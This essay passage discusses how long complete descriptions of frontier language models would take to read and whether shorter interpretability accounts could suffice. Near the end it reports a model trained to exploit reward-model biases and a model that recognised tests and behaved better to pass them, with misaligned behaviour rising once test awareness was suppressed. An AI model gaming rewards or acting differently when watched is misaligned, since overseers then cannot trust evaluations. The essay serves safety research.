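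At 2 bits per parameter, even all of Wikipedia and the textbooks would fill less than 1% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. A short reference to the rest would have to point to the training data, which readers outside the company usually don't have.

### Comparing the totals

| What one person reads | Working years | What moves the total most |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a billion features | 700 | The number of features |
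| A billion features, five minutes each | 42,000 | The number of features, then the minutes |
| Graphs for one 10,000-token trace | 5–10 | Whether a person or a machine groups the features |
| Graphs for a billion tokens | About 1,500 to 1 million | How often mechanisms recur |
| Everything a trillion parameters can store | 12,000–21,000 | Whether the account must be lossless |

For the feature list, raising the number of features from 12 million to a billion multiplies the total by 83, and raising the time per feature from five seconds to five minutes multiplies it by 60. For a single trace, automating the grouping divides the total by 350 to 700 but loses most of the detail. For a billion tokens, lowering the exponent from 1 to one half divides the time spent on new mechanisms by more than 30,000.

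These totals can't be added or averaged because each measures a different kind of description. A billion labels of 20 words, at six bits per word, hold 120 billion bits, or 6% of what a trillion parameters could store at 2 bits each. So the 700-year list cannot be a lossless account of such a model, even if every label is correct. It would name what the model represents but leave out most of the content. The capacity figures measure the size of a lossless account, but a reader could recover every stored fact from one and still not know how the model uses any of them.

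The trillion parameters are an assumption too, because the companies behind the leading closed models don't disclose their sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates those sizes by testing the models on 1,300 facts, many of them obscure. It bases the estimates on the relation between size and accuracy in 93 open models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters (90% range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2 trillion).

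Only two open models support the estimates above one trillion parameters. The estimates also fall when a model often declines to answer, which is probably why Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated at 236 billion and the older Opus 4.6 at 1.6 trillion. The test measures how much a model knows, expressed as the size of an open model that knows as much. For calculating the information total, that is arguably more useful than the true parameter count. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the range for GPT-5.5 implies that reading a lossless account would take about 17,500 to 317,000 working years.

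## Could a shorter account still count as complete?

Reading times of hundreds or thousands of working years suggest that nobody could understand a frontier model from a complete description of it. The argument has three premises:

1. A complete account has at least hundreds of millions of entries.
2. No person can read that much with understanding.
3. Understanding the model requires reading all of it.

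The conclusion follows if all three are true, so anyone who still hopes to understand a whole model has to reject at least one of them.

### Fewer families than features

The figure of hundreds of millions of features is an extrapolation from dictionaries, and a different unit of description could give a much lower one. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small model into parts. If the ratio of parts to weights stays the same, a trillion-weight model would have about 360 million parts. If instead describing all the parts always takes about as many numbers as there are weights, a trillion-weight model with 100 layers would have only about 9 million, and 20 words on each would take under seven working years to read. Both estimates extrapolate from an inexact decomposition of one small model, so they only show how much the premise depends on the choice of unit.

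Even a very long list of features may have a short description. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) points out that features often form families, such as detectors for the same pattern at different orientations, sizes or hues. The connections between families vary in the same regular way. Olah compares this to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it is structured.

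One family he mentions in language models is neurons for "token X in language Y". If 10,000 tokens each occur in 30 languages, that family has 300,000 members and 90 billion ordered pairs. A reader could replace the list of members with one rule plus lists of the 10,000 tokens and 30 languages. If the connections also follow a rule, the description of the 90 billion pairs becomes shorter too.

Olah calls the ideas in his essay extremely speculative. Most of his examples come from vision models, because superposition has made similar structure hard to find in language models. The dictionaries may also hide it, since transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, according to the overview on Neuronpedia. There is evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show lookup-table features instead. If the model really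 uses the helix, a few equations could replace many of the thousands of features that Ameisen and colleagues found for addition. Anthropic's researchers list as open questions how compactly those features could be described and whether they form families.

However, grouping features into families shortens the description of how a model stores information much more than the description of what it stores. Suppose a shop's database has ten million customer records with the same fields, and one record has a mark that lets the customer order without paying. A reader could learn from the list of fields that such marks exist, but not who has one. Similarly, one feature in a family could have an unusual connection, and a reader who knew only the rule for the family would miss it.

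Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can compress a model into something a person can grasp. They think it unlikely that an explanation of under a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, could capture the behaviour of an advanced model whose weights fill terabytes. If it could, they reason, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. They also quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

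This is a good argument against a one-paragraph account, but a useful account could be much longer than that and still much shorter than the weights. A thousand books of 250,000 words each would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of a two-terabyte file, and one person could read them in about nine years of full-time reading. A short account also doesn't imply that a small model could do the same job, because the account could explain the mechanisms and leave the stored facts in a reference table, while a working model needs the facts too.

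### Sharing the reading

One objection to the premise about reading is that a community can divide the work. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, yet a team can understand it well enough to certify it. Each part has a specification that limits how it affects the others, so one engineer can rely on another's work without repeating it.

Nobody writes such specifications for the parts of a trained network. A team could divide the reading cleanly only if the model consisted of modules that hardly affect each other, and the evidence on that is mixed. In networks built with separate branches, similar neurons end up in the same branch, and Olah cites a small experiment in which a comparable grouping appeared without any branches. But the grouping breaks down in later layers, probably because of superposition.

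In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan promote "basketball", and the word "sport" triggers a general pathway for naming sports that also promotes it. Someone who studied only one of these mechanisms could find a plausible explanation of the answer without knowing about the other.

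Experiments may not reveal what a shorter account leaves out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, lists self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering. When researchers switch off one component, others can compensate, so the component looks less important than it is. A person who tested only the features assigned to them could wrongly conclude that some don't matter.

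The readers could also be machines. Olah compares this to the four colour theorem, whose computer proof no human can understand. He admits that his reluctance to rely on automation is partly aesthetic. He also worries that an AI used to check the safety of AI systems may itself be untrustworthy, and that attempts to work around this could make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. He would accept automation if nothing else works, and suggests that AI could instead speed up the research while people verify the important parts.

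Anthropic's later statements contain the same tension. Its attribution-graph researchers wrote in 2025 that interpretability is "ultimately a human project", useful only as far as people can understand and trust its methods. But they also said that telling dozens of similar refusal features apart will take either a better grasp of the features' geometry or automated methods that label features better than people can. In announcing the work, Anthropic said that people may need AI assistance to make sense of the circuits behind long chains of reasoning.

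How much people can verify depends on how rare the errors are. If a machine mislabels 5% of the entries, a person who checks a few hundred at random will notice. If it mislabels one entry in a million and those are the dangerous ones, a random check of 10,000 entries has only a 1% chance of including any. People would need some way to tell which entries are important before checking them, and the machine's labels are a poor guide if those are what people distrust.

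### Looking things up

A description of a model might be useful the way an encyclopedia is, without anyone reading it from beginning to end. The hierarchical dictionaries that Anthropic's researchers hope for would suit this use. One proposal they mention, the meta-SAE, groups the features of an existing dictionary after training.

Suppose someone arranged a billion entries in a tree, with 1,000 general entries at the top and ten more specific ones under each entry. At 20 words per entry, the top level would take about 84 minutes to read. A reader could then reach any of the billion entries in another five minutes by choosing among ten entries at each of six steps. This assumes the choices are clear at every level. A concept that belongs under several headings would be harder to find.

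Programmers can translate a program into machine instructions to check a claim about it, but they rarely think in those instructions. Olah wants features and circuits to be a similar foundation, to which researchers can reduce their higher-level claims when in doubt.

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes a related case for trying to fully understand neural networks. Gao is the first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, but the post gives only his personal opinion. He compares experiments on a model's outward behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture can mislead. A debugger lets a programmer inspect any part of the running program without reading all of it, and often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong.

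A commenter on Gao's post gave the best reply to this idea, arguing that answering even one question with certainty requires all of the detail, because a person has to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Good heuristic arguments might be enough without certainty, but the commenter had become less optimistic about them because of self-repair and "negative heads", which are attention heads that work against the model's answer. The commenter also asked what would still distinguish such a project from the less ambitious approaches.

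The reply is stronger for some questions than for others. An intervention can confirm whether features for Texas contributed to a particular answer, even if nothing is known about the other features. But to find out whether anything in the model causes it to sabotage code, someone or something has to check every entry in the list.

If the description recorded connections reliably, a program could search a billion entries for those that feed into a given behaviour and show a person only the matches. Anthropic's researchers have done this on a small scale. They examined the global weights of features for "harmful requests" and found that the inputs came from features for many specific kinds of harm.

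The premise that understanding requires reading everything is therefore the weakest of the three. But a search can only find mechanisms that the description contains and that the person searching knows how to specify. It would miss any mechanism in the reconstruction error, and any that works through features whose labels don't suggest it. Searching the description also doesn't reduce the work of producing it.

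There may be no single description to search. Another commenter on Gao's post, a mathematician, asked whether small regions might cover all the relevant inputs, with an explanation of the model for each region but none that holds across all of them. The full account would then be a collection of local explanations, like the maps in an atlas, and its length would depend on the number of regions. Nobody has measured that number for a language model.

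### What researchers now aim for

Hendrycks and Hiscott would stop prioritizing the bottom-up approach. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They consider the returns from interpretability so far "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is a 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying the components involved in one task, then found that those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

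Nanda's team also gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, but judges past work toward it differently. The team sees real partial progress, including finding planning and features for familiar names, and doesn't rule out that the ambitious goal could be reached with enough time and investment. But it objects that researchers could not tell whether they were getting closer. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduce activations at a given sparsity, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough or what it could conclude from a partial improvement.

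The team learned more when it tested the dictionaries on a practical task. It had predicted that classifiers built on a few features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends starting with simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study. Nanda (2025) presented this change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the day after the team published its reasons.

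Gao thinks the ambitious goal has good measures of progress too. One is the test that Bricken and colleagues described, which runs the model on activations predicted from written explanations. By the strictest measures, he says, every existing technique scores exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests while their techniques improve. He would start with small models because he thinks an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

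As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The 2022 circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and didn't cover the MLP blocks. The newer one has about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the newer circuit comes from a model trained to be interpretable, and that full understanding might not be possible. A January 2026 post that links to his is about "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", so even very small networks can still be hard to interpret.

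These positions are closer than their titles suggest. In Neuronpedia's overview, Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire expect a patchwork of models and tools at different levels, as in biology, where molecular biologists and ecologists answer different questions. The groups disagree mainly about where the next researcher should work, and none claims that one person could hold a complete account of a frontier model in their head.

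### What a short account can miss

Anthropic's researchers studied a version of their model trained to score well with reward models, which rate answers during training. Among the habits they had trained into it was adding chocolate to recipes. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

A one-sentence explanation, that the model was trying to please its graders, would be supported by an intervention but leave out most of what produced the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for reward-model biases, the answer changed to "vegetables". But the attribution graph showed that this pathway was fairly weak. Features for ordinary cooking concepts, such as herbs, promoted "chocolate" more strongly and did not depend on the bias features. Training had apparently also created a direct link from recipes to chocolate.

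Omissions matter most when someone wants to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. The Anthropic team warns that its present method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, so failing to find a problem should reduce a person's suspicion only slightly. Let $d$ be the probability, before looking, that the model contains a dangerous mechanism, and $q$ the chance that the method would find it. If the method never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining probability is

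$$\frac{d\,(1-q)}{1-dq}$$

Suppose $d$ is 10%. The other numbers in the table follow from the formula, and the values of $q$ are only illustrations.

| Chance of finding the mechanism if it exists | Probability that it exists after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Reducing the risk to one in 10,000 would take a method that finds more than 99.9% of such mechanisms. A summary that covers 99% of what a model does may fall well short of that, because the missing 1% isn't a random sample. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that compression tends to lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that the risks are often in these cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations can lead learners to overlook exceptions.

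The same incomplete knowledge can be enough to show that a problem exists. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. According to Nanda's team, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

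The researchers understood very little of the rest of the model, and didn't need to. Their experiment showed that the original score of 0% was misleading, but the true rate may not be 8%, because subtracting the vector removed only part of the model's awareness of the test and could have had side effects.

Whether a partial account is enough therefore depends on the claim it has to support.

| Purpose | Is a partial account enough? |
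|---|---|
| Explaining one answer | Often, if interventions confirm the main steps and the account states what it leaves out |
| Discovering an unexpected mechanism | Yes, because a confirmed discovery stands whatever remains unknown |
| Changing a known behaviour | Often, if tests can measure both the change and its side effects |
| Predicting behaviour on rare or unfamiliar inputs | Only where the known mechanisms still determine the output |
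| Guaranteeing that a model will never deceive anyone | No |

Amodei mentions laws that require companies to explain their decisions as one reason to want interpretability. Such a law falls under the first row. A bank that rejects a loan application would need to explain that decision, but not the rest of its model's behavior. But an explanation like the one-sentence account of the chocolate answer could name a real cause and leave out a more important one.

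For the guarantee in the last row, Nanda recommended a portfolio of methods in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025. Each method would add some confidence that a system is safe, and the portfolio would include simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Three methods that each find half of all dangerous mechanisms would together miss one in eight if they fail independently. If all three miss the same half, using them together is no better than using one. Researchers can't tell which is the case without knowing some of the mechanisms the methods missed, so they plant hidden goals in test models and see which methods find them.
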